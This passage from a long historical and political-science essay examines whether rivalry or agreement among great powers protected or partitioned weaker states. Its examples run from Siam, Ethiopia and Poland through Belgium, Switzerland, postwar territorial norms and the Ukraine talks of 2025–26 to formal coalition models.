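| 1893 | France | Land east of the Mekong, including most of modern Laos | An end to the French blockade |
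| 1904 | France | Land west of the Mekong near Luang Prabang, and territory further south | French withdrawal from the port of Chanthaburi |
| 1907 | France | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon | Two smaller districts, and legal authority over France's Asian subjects |
| 1909 | Britain | Its rights over Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis | Legal authority over British subjects, and a loan of £4 million |

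Jeshurun credits the 1896 declaration, more than the better-known agreement of 1904, with securing Siam's independence. That seems right for the centre of the kingdom, although Britain's threat of war had protected it before the declaration. Siam lost outer provinces both while Britain and France were still quarrelling (the east bank of the Mekong) and after they had agreed (Battambang and the Malay states).

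The Siamese government also reorganised its administration and law courts, and bargained over what it gave up. According to Jeshurun, Siam's American adviser offered Britain the Malay states, and Chonlaworn (2020) asks in *Lost Territory?* whether Siam lost them or surrendered them. An account based on sources in London and Paris probably understates Siam's role, and Jeshurun thought the archives in Bangkok might show more of what Siamese diplomats achieved.

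### China and the Open Door notes

China also survived among rivals, though its defeat by Japan in 1895 had set off a rush for leased ports and spheres of influence. In September 1899 the American secretary of state, John Hay, sent the powers the first of the Open Door notes. He asked each power to let the others trade on equal terms within its sphere, but did not ask any of them to give up their spheres. Most agreed on condition that everyone else did, and Russia avoided a clear answer. Hay nevertheless announced that they had all accepted. In July 1900, with foreign troops on their way to Peking, he added that the United States wanted to preserve China's territorial and administrative unity.

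It's hard to see how Hay's Open Door notes saved China, as they are often said to have done. Early in 1901 he told Japan that the United States would not use force to uphold them. He had recently asked whether Japan would mind an American naval base on the Chinese coast, and Japan had reminded him of his own policy of keeping China's territory intact.

China's size better explains why the powers did not divide it. The country had around 400 million people, and at least six powers had claims to satisfy. The powers also needed a Chinese government to collect their money. In 1901 they imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver, payable over 39 years and secured largely on customs and salt revenue. If they had divided the country, they would have had to work out who owed the debt.

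Rivalry between the powers gave weaker peoples little protection where fewer powers were involved, as in Manchuria. Russia and Japan fought over it in 1904–05, then secretly divided it into two spheres of influence in 1907. Japan invaded in 1931 and took all of it alone.

### Ethiopia wins at Adwa and loses in 1936

European powers had assigned Ethiopia to Italy before Italy tried to conquer it. Italy claimed a protectorate under an 1889 treaty whose Italian and Amharic texts differed on this point, and in 1891 Britain agreed that most of the country lay in Italy's sphere. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim and bought rifles, some from Italy and many through French territory on the coast. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, his army of perhaps 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

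The Anglo-Italian deal did little to help Italy take Ethiopia, because the Ethiopians defeated the Italian army. But they won partly because the Europeans disagreed. France had not accepted Italy's claim, and French merchants kept selling weapons to the Ethiopians.

This changed when Menelik's health failed. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* describes how Britain, France and Italy, which he had played against one another, came together because they expected his empire to break up after his death. In an agreement signed on 13 December 1906, printed by the U.S. State Department (1906), they promised to preserve Ethiopia's integrity and agreed that none of them would intervene without the other two. Article 4 listed the interests they would safeguard if the existing order broke down. Britain wanted the waters of the Nile basin, and France wanted the zone of its railway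 from Djibouti. Italy wanted a "territorial connection" between its colonies in Eritrea and Somaliland. This would have run west of Addis Ababa and cut the country in two.

The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament on 1 November that the agreement's validity was "not dependent upon Menelik's consent" (Hansard, 1906). Menelik thanked the three governments for their good intentions but stipulated that the agreement should not limit his sovereign rights (Hansard, 10 December). The powers also signed a companion agreement on arms imports, which was to run for at least twelve years (FCDO, 1907). This was arguably more dangerous for Ethiopia, because access to weapons from a rival power had helped it win at Adwa.

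Menelik died in 1913, and the empire did not break up. The powers had agreed on what to do if Ethiopia collapsed, but without a collapse none of them was willing to fight another battle like Adwa.

Italy invaded Ethiopia alone in October 1935, with aircraft and poison gas. Britain and France had stopped arms sales to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia much more because Italy made its own weapons. In December the British foreign secretary and the French prime minister drafted a plan to give Italy a large part of the country, but it leaked to the press and was dropped after a public outcry. Italian troops took Addis Ababa the following May. The powers had made no partition agreement, but Britain and France would not fight to stop Italy. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941 with the help of British forces, after Italy had entered the Second World War against Britain.

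### Fazal's research on state death

Siam, China and Ethiopia are famous partly because they are exceptions, so they are a poor guide to how weak states usually fared between rivals. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal looked at states in general and tested whether buffer states were more likely to disappear than others.

Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, even if the state keeps its name and people. The dataset begins in 1816 and covers states with at least half a million inhabitants and diplomatic recognition. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Fazal later revised the list of states, and *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that about a quarter died violently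 between 1816 and 1945. On average, one state disappeared every three years in that period. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back.

According to the notes, a buffer state's risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states, after accounting for military strength, alliances and the sharp fall in conquest after 1945. To illustrate with an invented figure, if an ordinary state had a 0.5 per cent chance of violent death each year, a buffer state would have a 1.2 per cent chance, and over fifty years the risks would be about 22 and 45 per cent. Military strength made surprisingly little difference to survival.

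Fazal attributes the danger to buffer states to a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because someone can't be trusted to keep it. Suppose two rivals each have a strength of 10 and the state between them has 4. Both might prefer to leave it alone, since it keeps their armies apart. But if one seizes it, the balance becomes 14 to 10. Neither can prove that it won't try, so each has a reason to seize it first.

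Two rival powers can divide the buffer equally. Neither then has to watch for a sudden move by the other, and each can verify what the other holds more easily than a promise of restraint. Frederick's plan for Poland worked roughly this way. But the weaker people can lose as much when the powers fail to agree as when they agree. Japan fought China and then Russia over Korea, and annexed all of it in 1910.

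Rivals can also fail to divide a buffer, or decide not to. They may both want a part that cannot be split, such as a capital or a river mouth. Dividing the buffer would also give them a common frontier, bringing their armies face to face. One of them may already get what it wants through trade, as Britain did in Siam. *Small States in Great Power Politics* (Efremova, 2019) argues that a buffer can soften its neighbours' rivalry, which gives them some reason to keep it.

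Deals can also fail after the victim has lost. In 1865 Brazil and Argentina agreed on the land each would take from Paraguay, and by 1870 they had thoroughly defeated it in a catastrophic war. Fazal counts Paraguay among the states that died between rivals. But Brazil then decided that Argentina was getting too much, signed its own peace with Paraguay in 1872 and backed it against Argentina's larger claims. Paraguay lost a lot of territory but survived as a country.

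Fazal's finding makes it harder to believe that disagreement among the strong generally helps the weak. It can't show how much harm partition agreements did, because Fazal counts buffers seized by one rival and buffers divided among several as the same thing. Poland's partitions came before 1816, so they are a case study and not part of the data, and the recognition rule leaves out most of the African states that Europeans conquered. Location also may not be the whole explanation. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) find that involvement in a territorial dispute also reliably predicts a state's death.

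### What agreement added in Poland and Africa

Poland is the best evidence that an agreement changed the outcome. Without the deal of 1772, Poland would most likely have kept more of its land but stayed under Russian influence, unless Austria and Russia had gone to war. The deal removed much of the danger of war for Russia, Prussia and Austria, and troops entered the agreed districts less than six months after the February convention.

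The timing of later events supports the same conclusion, since the Poles lost Prussia's protection after its quarrel with Austria had ended. We can be fairly confident that a Polish state would have lasted longer if its neighbours had kept quarrelling. It is much less certain that it would have been independent, given Russia's hold on its politics.

The case that agreement among the powers caused the loss of land is weaker in Africa. France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and Britain annexed Lagos in 1861, long before the Berlin Conference. By the 1880s European armies had quinine, steamboats and machine guns, and could defeat most African states one at a time. European powers would probably have taken most of the continent even without a general agreement. Their rivalry even sped up the takeover at first, as the race for treaties showed.

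Agreement between the powers made conquest safer for them and took away their victims' best alternative, which was to seek protection from a rival power. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in what is now Guinea and its neighbours, bought modern rifles through British Sierra Leone and asked Britain several times for protection against France. Britain refused because it had accepted France's claim to his territory. He still held out until 1898. With Britain as an ally, he might have lasted longer or got better terms, but he would very likely have ended up under British rule.

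Africans would not necessarily have fared better if the powers had quarrelled more. When Britain and Germany fought in East Africa during the First World War, roughly 100,000 African porters died in British service alone.

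## When have agreements among strong states protected weaker ones?

The Anglo-French declaration of 1896 covered only the middle of Siam, and neither government promised to fight for it. The great powers had made fuller promises to Switzerland in 1815 and to Belgium in 1839, and after 1945 nearly every government accepted a general rule against taking land by force. These cases are the best evidence that strong states can agree to let weaker ones keep their land.

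### Switzerland in 1815

France occupied Switzerland in 1798, and the next year French armies fought Austrian and Russian armies there. Both sides wanted the Alpine passes, from which an army could threaten both eastern France and northern Italy. On 20 November 1815 Austria, Britain, France, Portugal, Prussia and Russia recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality and guaranteed its territory.

Austria and France each gained an assurance that the other would stay out of the passes. The other guarantors gained another barrier against France, which they had fought for most of the previous two decades. The Swiss parliament accepted the terms in advance, and a diplomat from Geneva, Charles Pictet de Rochemont, drafted the declaration.

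The Swiss also defended their neutrality themselves. In 1871, when about 87,000 French soldiers fled across the border from the Prussians, the Swiss army disarmed and interned them.

By the summer of 1940 Germany and Italy controlled almost all the land around Switzerland, and German officers were drafting plans to invade. The great powers' 1815 promise to respect Swiss neutrality is unlikely to have stopped Hitler. Switzerland survived mainly because it would have been hard to conquer and was useful to Germany while independent. The Swiss army was preparing to hold the Alps and destroy the rail tunnels, which Germany needed for trade with Italy, and Germany also bought Swiss arms and used Swiss banks.

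### Belgium from 1839 to 1914

The Belgians broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. The great powers had joined the two countries in 1815 to contain France, so the revolt mattered to all of them. French diplomats suggested dividing Belgium among its neighbours. Britain did not want France near Antwerp, and the five great powers chose instead to create a single neutral state, which they guaranteed in the Treaty of London of 19 April 1839.

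Britain thereby kept the coast opposite the Thames out of the hands of any great power. France got rid of a kingdom designed to contain it, and Prussia kept French troops further from the Rhineland. Austria and Russia gained the least, though they too avoided a general war. The Belgians also owed their independence partly to the Poles, whose failed rising against Russian rule began in November 1830. Tsar Nicholas I had wanted to help the Dutch king crush the Belgian revolt, but he needed his army in Poland.

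The Belgians had less say than the Swiss. Despite bitter protests, the powers made them hand back parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that they had governed for years.

The guarantee nearly gave way to a partition in 1866. Prussia had just defeated Austria, and France wanted compensation. The French ambassador gave Bismarck a draft treaty under which Prussia would help France take Belgium. Bismarck kept the draft and had it published in *The Times* in July 1870, when Prussia was at war with France. Britain then signed treaties with both sides, promising to fight whichever of them entered Belgium, and neither side entered it.

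In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on going through Belgium, because France had heavily fortified its border with Germany. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage and offered to pay for any damage. Belgium refused, German troops crossed the frontier on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany that night. Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years, and its soldiers killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months. Belgium came out of the war independent and with slightly more land.

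Britain's promise to Belgium was not its only reason for fighting. On 29 July 1914, its cabinet agreed that any decision about Belgium would rest more on policy than on legal obligation. Britain had also helped guarantee Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867, but it did not go to war when German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August. The Luxembourg guarantee was more loosely worded, but Luxembourg also had no coast from which Germany could threaten Britain.

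The Belgian guarantee held for 75 years and then failed to deter one of its guarantors from invading. It still gave Belgium a powerful defender, which Poland never had.

In 1856 the powers made a similar promise, to respect the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire, but they broke it much sooner. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) describes how Europeans went on taking Ottoman land, from the Russian invasion of 1877 to Italy's conquest of Tripolitania, in modern Libya, in 1911. Goettlich argues that they did so because they did not count the Ottomans as "civilised". Weakness alone can't explain it, because the same powers respected the colonies of small states such as Belgium.

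### From a rule among empires to a rule for all states

According to Goettlich, European states took no territory from each other's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914. Britain and Russia came close to war over Panjdeh in 1885, when Russian troops defeated an Afghan force on a frontier that Britain had promised to defend. But the commission drawing that frontier kept working, and Russia gave up other land to keep Panjdeh.

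The finding depends partly on definitions. Goettlich counts only European members of the post-Napoleonic order, which excludes the United States and its seizure of Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898. Still, a rule against conquest worked well among the empires for a century, while the same empires were conquering most of Africa, and the people living in the colonies got nothing from it.

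The rule broadened in stages. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of August 1928, fifteen states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and more than sixty eventually joined. The pact had no means of enforcement, and Japan, one of the original signatories, invaded Manchuria three years later. The United States responded in 1932 by refusing to recognise the conquest. Goettlich credits the United States more than Europe with making the rule universal, although Fazal observes that the country began to promote it only after completing its own expansion.

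Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter made the Security Council responsible for enforcing this rule and gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each a veto there. From the start, the strongest states could therefore break the rule and block any Council action against them.

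### The African decision of 1964

Only four of the UN's 51 founding members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Most of the continent was still under colonial rule, and the Charter's protection of states did not stop France from fighting to keep Algeria or the Netherlands from fighting to keep Indonesia. By 1970 the UN had 127 members, and most of the new ones were former colonies.

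The rule against conquest came before these peoples had states and votes, but it did little for them until they had both. They won independence through their own political movements and wars, when the European empires were exhausted and neither superpower wanted to preserve them. The new states then helped decide what the rule meant.

*Territorial Conflicts on the World Stage* (Methfessel, 2025) traces how African and Asian governments defended territorial integrity, a principle they endorsed at the Bandung Conference in 1955. In July 1960, Katanga, a mineral-rich province of the newly independent Congo, tried to secede with help from Belgium, the former colonial ruler. Most African and Asian states saw this as a continuation of colonialism. They put pressure on the UN, which moved towards restoring the Congo's unity, and the secession ended in January 1963.

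In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity met in Cairo and called the borders that existed at independence "a tangible reality". Its members pledged "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". Most of these were the old colonial borders.

African leaders had a practical reason to accept inherited borders. Almost every African state contained people whom a neighbour might claim, or a region that might want to leave, so a government that challenged another state's borders put its own at risk. Somalia, which wanted to unite all ethnic Somalis, had the most to gain from changing borders and objected. When it invaded Ethiopia in 1977, the Soviet Union abandoned it and armed Ethiopia instead, Cuba sent troops, and Somalia had to withdraw. The UN Watercourses Convention's *Territorial integrity* notes that in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated keeping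 inherited borders as a principle of general international law.

The pledge protected states, but not necessarily the peoples within them. In 1967 the region of Biafra tried to leave Nigeria. Nigeria's blockade caused mass starvation, and perhaps a million people or more died. Most African governments supported Nigeria, and only four recognised Biafra.

West Papua is an even harder case. The Dutch kept this half of New Guinea when Indonesia became independent, but Indonesia claimed it. In 1962 the United States, worried about Soviet influence in Indonesia, pressed the Netherlands to sign a treaty handing the territory over. The Papuans were not a party to it. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty with no votes against. The treaty promised the Papuans an "act of free choice" by 1969, but Indonesia picked the people who would choose and intimidated them. Methfessel reports that informed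 outsiders expected independence to win a free vote.

African states could also divide land themselves. In November 1975 Spain agreed to leave Western Sahara to Morocco and Mauritania, and the following April the two countries split it. Nobody asked the Sahrawis who lived there. Mauritania gave up its share in 1979 after a guerrilla war, and Morocco took that share too.

### What the data show

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, made the best-known case that states had come to accept a rule against changing borders by force. Zacher listed territorial conflicts between states since 1648 and counted how many redistributed land. Goettlich reprints the figures, and the last column gives the share of conflicts that redistributed land, calculated from those figures.

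| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed land | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The drop after 1945 is large, but land still changed hands about once every five years in 1946–2000, as it had in 1815–1917. States fought over territory more often than before, but a much smaller share of these conflicts moved a border. There were also several times as many states after decolonisation, so any one state was much less likely to lose land.

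Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, looked for smaller seizures that earlier researchers had missed. Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than previous work suggested. Before 1945, a state typically started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often grabbed a small area and tried to avoid a war, a tactic known as a fait accompli. They tend to choose places with few people and no garrison.

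Altman's 2026 book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Many wars since 1945 began when a government wrongly expected its rival to accept a small seizure of land.

The Economist drew a more cheerful conclusion from Altman's data. When it left out small islands and unpopulated areas, violent attempts to take territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none. Altman does not dispute this decline in large conquests, which matters most to people who fear losing their country. The disagreement is about its cause. If states had truly accepted that borders are fixed, they should have stopped taking small pieces of territory too. They didn't, so Altman concludes that fear of starting a war restrains them.

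General guarantees of territorial integrity may protect states better than bans on taking territory by force alone. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, compared these two kinds of treaty over two centuries. General guarantees were associated with less territorial conflict, while the narrower bans were associated with more. States may sign the narrower kind when they already expect trouble, which would explain some of the difference. The strongest effect came from pressure by other states that had accepted a general guarantee.

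### Why large conquests became rare

Researchers have proposed at least six causes, and none of them fits every region.

Conquest may be less profitable than it was when most wealth came from land, since invaders can't easily seize skills and supply chains. This plausibly explains why rich countries kept their borders, but not why poor states with valuable mines and farmland kept theirs. Trade is also an incomplete explanation, because European states traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war.

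Nuclear weapons and rival alliances made moving a border in Cold War Europe very dangerous, but few governments in Africa or Latin America had to worry about nuclear war with their neighbours.

American power mattered most clearly in Kuwait. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and declared it part of Iraq. An American-led coalition with UN authority expelled the Iraqi army within seven months. Kuwait was both a UN member and a major oil producer, and it's hard to tell how much each of these motivated the coalition. In West Papua, by contrast, the United States backed Indonesia, the state that wanted the land.

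Zacher gives much of the credit to Western democracies, whose governments supported the rule partly out of principle and partly because it served them. Moral change probably helped. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, argues that a norm about territory is too narrow an explanation, because declarations of war and peace treaties have also become rare. On this view, governments came to regard war itself as illegitimate, and now often refuse to recognise what others win by it. But many governments that respected borders were dictatorships that brutalised their own people, so a general improvement in morals can't be the full explanation.

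Fear of setting a precedent explains Africa best. It gave even governments that disliked each other a reason to defend the same rule.

The remaining seizures often have petty motives. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the value of the land and the ethnicity of the people on it mostly do not explain them. States more often take territory to be seen taking it, and ambitious officers do it to advance their careers. A rule that deters conquest by making it unprofitable will do little to stop people with these motives.

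### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in return Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. If someone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, they would go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

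The English text calls these promises "assurances". American negotiators avoided the word "guarantees" because it might have suggested a duty to send troops.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia did not take part. President Vladimir Putin argued that if Ukraine had been through a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. Prussia had used much the same excuse to abandon Poland in 1792. In February 2022 Russia invaded on a far larger scale, and that September it declared four more Ukrainian regions its own, although it did not fully control them.

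The general rule against conquest did more for Ukraine than the Budapest Memorandum, though not enough. In October 2022, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexations, and five voted against. Western governments sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions, but no government sent its army to fight for Ukraine. Ukraine kept about four-fifths of its territory, mostly because its own soldiers defended it.

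American support then weakened. In February 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity, and only 93 states voted for it.

### Talks with and without Ukraine

American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in February 2025 to discuss the war, without Ukraine. In August, President Donald Trump met Putin in Alaska, again without Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who flew to Washington three days later with several European leaders. In November, a plan with 28 points that American and Russian envoys had worked on together was leaked. Under the plan, Ukraine would have given up the part of the Donetsk region that its army still held. The United States would have invested 100 billion dollars of frozen Russian money in rebuilding Ukraine and kept half the profits, which was uncomfortably close to compensation. Ukraine and European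 governments objected, and the Americans revised the plan.

Ukraine had a larger part in the talks of late 2026. On 20 October the American envoy Steve Witkoff presented new proposals to Zelensky and European representatives in Oslo, according to Meduza's *Why Kyiv is skeptical of Trump's renewed peace negotiations* (2026). The reported outline would make the Donbas, the eastern region that includes Donetsk, a demilitarised zone. Ukraine would stop trying to join NATO, but would receive investment and join the European Union. Russia would face lighter sanctions and might sell gas to Europe again. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) cautions that these are only outlines, which reached the press through Ukrainian officials.

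On 10 November the United States, Russia and Ukraine resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi while European governments pushed to be included (AP, 2026, *High-stakes Ukraine talks resume as Europe pushes to be included*). Russia claimed to hold land in the Donbas that Ukraine controls. Zelensky said afterwards that the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's version (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*). Ukraine benefited from being present, since nobody else at the table had much reason to correct Russia's claim.

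Other meetings still left Ukraine out. A Kremlin aide denied that Russia had agreed to let Europeans join the next round (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Aide Denies Russia Agreed to Include Europe in Ukraine Peace Talks*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, their first meeting in 15 months (The Business Times, *Trump meets Putin for first time in 15 months, talks Ukraine*, 2026). When asked beforehand, Trump said he would not make a deal without Ukraine (Shpodareva, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The day after the meeting, he declined to discuss security guarantees for Ukraine before a broader peace deal (Erickson and Chiacu, *Trump cites good talks with Putin on Ukraine*, 2026). By 2 December, American and European officials were preparing ideas to share with Russia (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026).

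For now the talks look more like pressure on a weaker party to settle than a partition between two powers, since the United States is not asking for Ukrainian land. Whether that changes depends on what happens if Ukraine refuses. The Polish deputies of 1773 had foreign troops in their capital, while Ukraine has a large army and European money, and has already turned down terms that Washington supported. But it also relies on American intelligence and weapons, which the United States briefly withheld in March 2025, so refusing could seriously harm it.

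### Are spheres of influence returning?

The United States has begun to talk openly like a power with a sphere of influence. Its national security strategy of late 2025 announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy of keeping outside powers away from the Americas. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump has also threatened to take over Greenland and the Panama Canal.

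A sphere of influence needs the other powers to accept it, however, and there is little public sign that they have. Russia and China condemned the operation in Venezuela. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. By Russia's account, they agreed to raise oil and gas production and repeated that a nuclear war would have no winners (CBS News' *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting*). They announced no division of territory or influence, but great powers have kept some earlier deals secret for years, so one could still exist.

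Scholars disagree about how much damage a bad settlement in Ukraine would do. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers will be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if governments recognise the transfer. Goettlich thinks the rule against conquest is more likely to change than to disappear. States might come to weigh territorial integrity against other principles, such as self-determination. Russia could then claim places with many Russians, but it would struggle to justify invading Mongolia. Taiwan would be in more danger than most, because few governments recognise it as a state.

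This is a fair correction to the idea that the only alternative to today's rule is no rule. It should not reassure anyone who lives in one of the exceptions, because the nineteenth-century empires also had rules.

### What separates protection from partition

Their value as barriers helped protect Switzerland and Belgium. A mountain pass or a port opposite the Thames is most useful to a rival that holds all of it, so each power cared more about keeping the others out than about getting a piece. Polish land was easier to divide, because Prussia could take its corridor and Austria its salt mines without either ruining the other's gains.

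A promise also needed a backer that would lose if it was broken and was able to act. Britain fought for Belgium in 1914, and the United States fought for Kuwait in 1991. The Budapest Memorandum had no such backer, since one signatory was the attacker and the other two had deliberately avoided promising troops. The Berlin Act's promises to the Congolese were weaker still, because no signatory had a duty to enforce them.

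Guarantees worked better for people who could defend themselves. Swiss troops in the Alps gave Germany a reason to leave Switzerland alone even after the diplomatic reasons had gone. Ukraine's army is the main reason the country's future is still open to negotiation.

The size and clarity of a violation matter too. Germany could not march through Belgium without everyone knowing, so Britain had to decide at once. In Crimea, Russia used soldiers without insignia and took the peninsula almost without a fight, before other governments had agreed on what was happening. The small seizures Altman describes exploit the same weakness, because each is too minor to be worth a war.

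In the African pledge of 1964, unlike the European guarantees, the weak states made the rule themselves and each of them needed it, so they did not have to rely on a great power's interest in a particular coast or pass. But the pledge covered only its members. The continent's governments had promised to respect borders, yet two of them divided the Sahrawis' land.

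## What do formal models predict about when a coalition divides an outsider's wealth?

African governments defended one another's borders in 1964 partly because any of them might have been the next to lose land. Great powers that divide an outsider could have the same fear, since they might turn on each other once the victim is gone. Political scientists and economists have modeled when this fear should deter a coalition. Their models suggest that it protects some weak parties but not others, and that small differences in strength can determine which.

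### Essential and inessential states

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want as many resources as possible but also want to keep their state sovereign. Niou and Ordeshook developed the theory with Gregory Rose in a 1989 book, *The Balance of Power*. The three distinguish system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which wealth and power shift only because some economies do better than others. A state can therefore lose a great deal of land even under system stability.

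In the basic model, each state holds an amount of a single resource, which stands for both wealth and military strength. A coalition wins if its members hold more than half of the total, R. A winning coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from winning. A state is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, and inessential otherwise. The other states can eliminate an inessential state because no coalition needs its help to win.

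Suppose three strong states hold 100, 90 and 80, and a weaker one holds d.

| d | Half of the total | 90 and 80 together | 100 and d together | The weaker state is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 170 (win) | 130 (lose) | inessential |
| 60 | 165 | 170 (win) | 160 (lose) | inessential |
| 75 | 172.5 | 170 (lose) | 175 (win) | essential |

When the fourth state's strength, d, is 60, any two of the strong states can win by themselves. When d is 75, the states with 90 and 80 need the fourth state to beat the strongest, and the strongest can beat them with the fourth state's help. The threshold is 70, the combined strength of the second and third states minus that of the first (90 + 80 − 100). A small state is in the best position when one of its neighbours is nearly as strong as the other two combined, because it then needs little strength to change which side wins. If the three neighbours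 had 100 each, the fourth state would need 100 as well.

An essential state can survive by giving up resources. If the others threaten to divide the state with 75, it can transfer resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half of the total, 172.5. The others then can't defeat the strongest state, and they won't help it grow, because with any more than half it could take everything. The weak state has given up 72.5 of its 75, but it survives. This is a worst case, since it may be able to survive by giving up less. A state with 60 doesn't have this option, because even if it gave away everything, the strongest would have only 160 of the 165 it needs. Siam made a similar but much milder trade when it gave up its outer provinces and kept the centre.

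The model also shows when a partition makes one of the partners the next victim. If d is 30 and the strong states split it equally, they end up with 110, 100 and 90. Each has less than half of the 300 and still needs a partner to win, so all three remain essential and none becomes the next victim. The same is true if the strongest takes all 30, because it would have 130 and the other two could still stop it with 170. In an example like this one, a weak state is inessential exactly when its whole wealth could not lift the strongest state past half. The strong states may still quarrel over how to divide that wealth, but none of them needs the weak state to survive.

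This changes when d is 75. If the strongest state took all 75, it would hold 175 of 345 and could defeat the other two together, so they would have good reason to prevent this.

In a later article, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook looked for conditions under which a balance of power protects every state, with no outside authority to enforce agreements. They found "at least one world" where it does, and compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Their result shows that weak states can survive under anarchy, but not that they usually do.

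### Self-enforcing coalitions

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied who is left after all the purges in ruling groups, such as juntas, whose members can't make binding promises.

Each player has a fixed amount of power. Some members of a group can expel the rest if they hold more than half of the group's total power, though the paper also allows stricter thresholds. Expelled players lose everything, and their power disappears. The remaining players share a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

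A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. We can apply this definition by starting with the smallest groups and working up. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody to expel. Two players are self-enforcing only if they are equally strong, since otherwise the stronger expels the weaker. Three players of unequal power are self-enforcing if none of them has more than half of their combined power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

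The predicted survivors are the members of the weakest self-enforcing group that holds more than half of everyone's combined power. If no group smaller than the whole meets both conditions, everyone stays.

When three players have powers of 2, 4 and 5, no one is expelled. The players with 4 and 5 could together expel the player with 2, but the player with 5 would then have more than half of the remaining 9 and would expel the player with 4. In this case, the weakest player is protected because the player with 4 fears being next.

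Dividing an outsider's wealth stops working when there are enough strong players to restrain each other. One example adds an outsider to a coalition of three players with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, which is self-enforcing on its own.

| Outsider's power | Who survives | Outsider's share | Share of 3 | Share of 4 | Share of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 3 and 4 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 0% |

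An outsider with 0.5 is too weak to be a useful partner. If it joined the players with 3 and 4 to expel the strongest player, the player with 4 would hold more than half of their combined 7.5 and could expel the other two. The three strong players therefore remove the outsider, and each gains slightly.

An outsider with power of 1.5 is just strong enough to form a stable coalition with the players who have 3 and 4. Together they have 8.5, which is more than half of the total of 13.5, and they can trust each other because none of them has more than half of the coalition's power. The players with 3 and 4 would rather share with a weak partner than a strong one, so they join the outsider and remove the strongest player, who has 5. This works only if the outsider's power is above 1, because otherwise the player with 4 would have at least half of the coalition's power.

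Being strongest is therefore dangerous in this model. In follow-up work, Acemoglu and colleagues let the game continue indefinitely and powers change, and find that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition. In the example, if the player with 5 could cut its power to 3.9, the predicted survivors would be 1.5, 3 and 3.9, and the player with 4 would be excluded. They also find that the smallest winning coalition forms in democracies, while ruling coalitions in non-democracies are larger because rulers who fear each other keep more partners than they need to win. These results depend on players caring enough about the future, and sufficiently short-sighted players behave differently.

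### Why the two models disagree about the strongest

The two models can make opposite predictions about the same example. Suppose four states have resources of 100, 90, 80 and 30. In the balance-of-power model, the state with 30 is exposed to elimination. The self-enforcing model predicts that the states with 90, 80 and 30 will combine and remove the one with 100. Together they hold 200 of the 300, and none of them has more than half of that 200.

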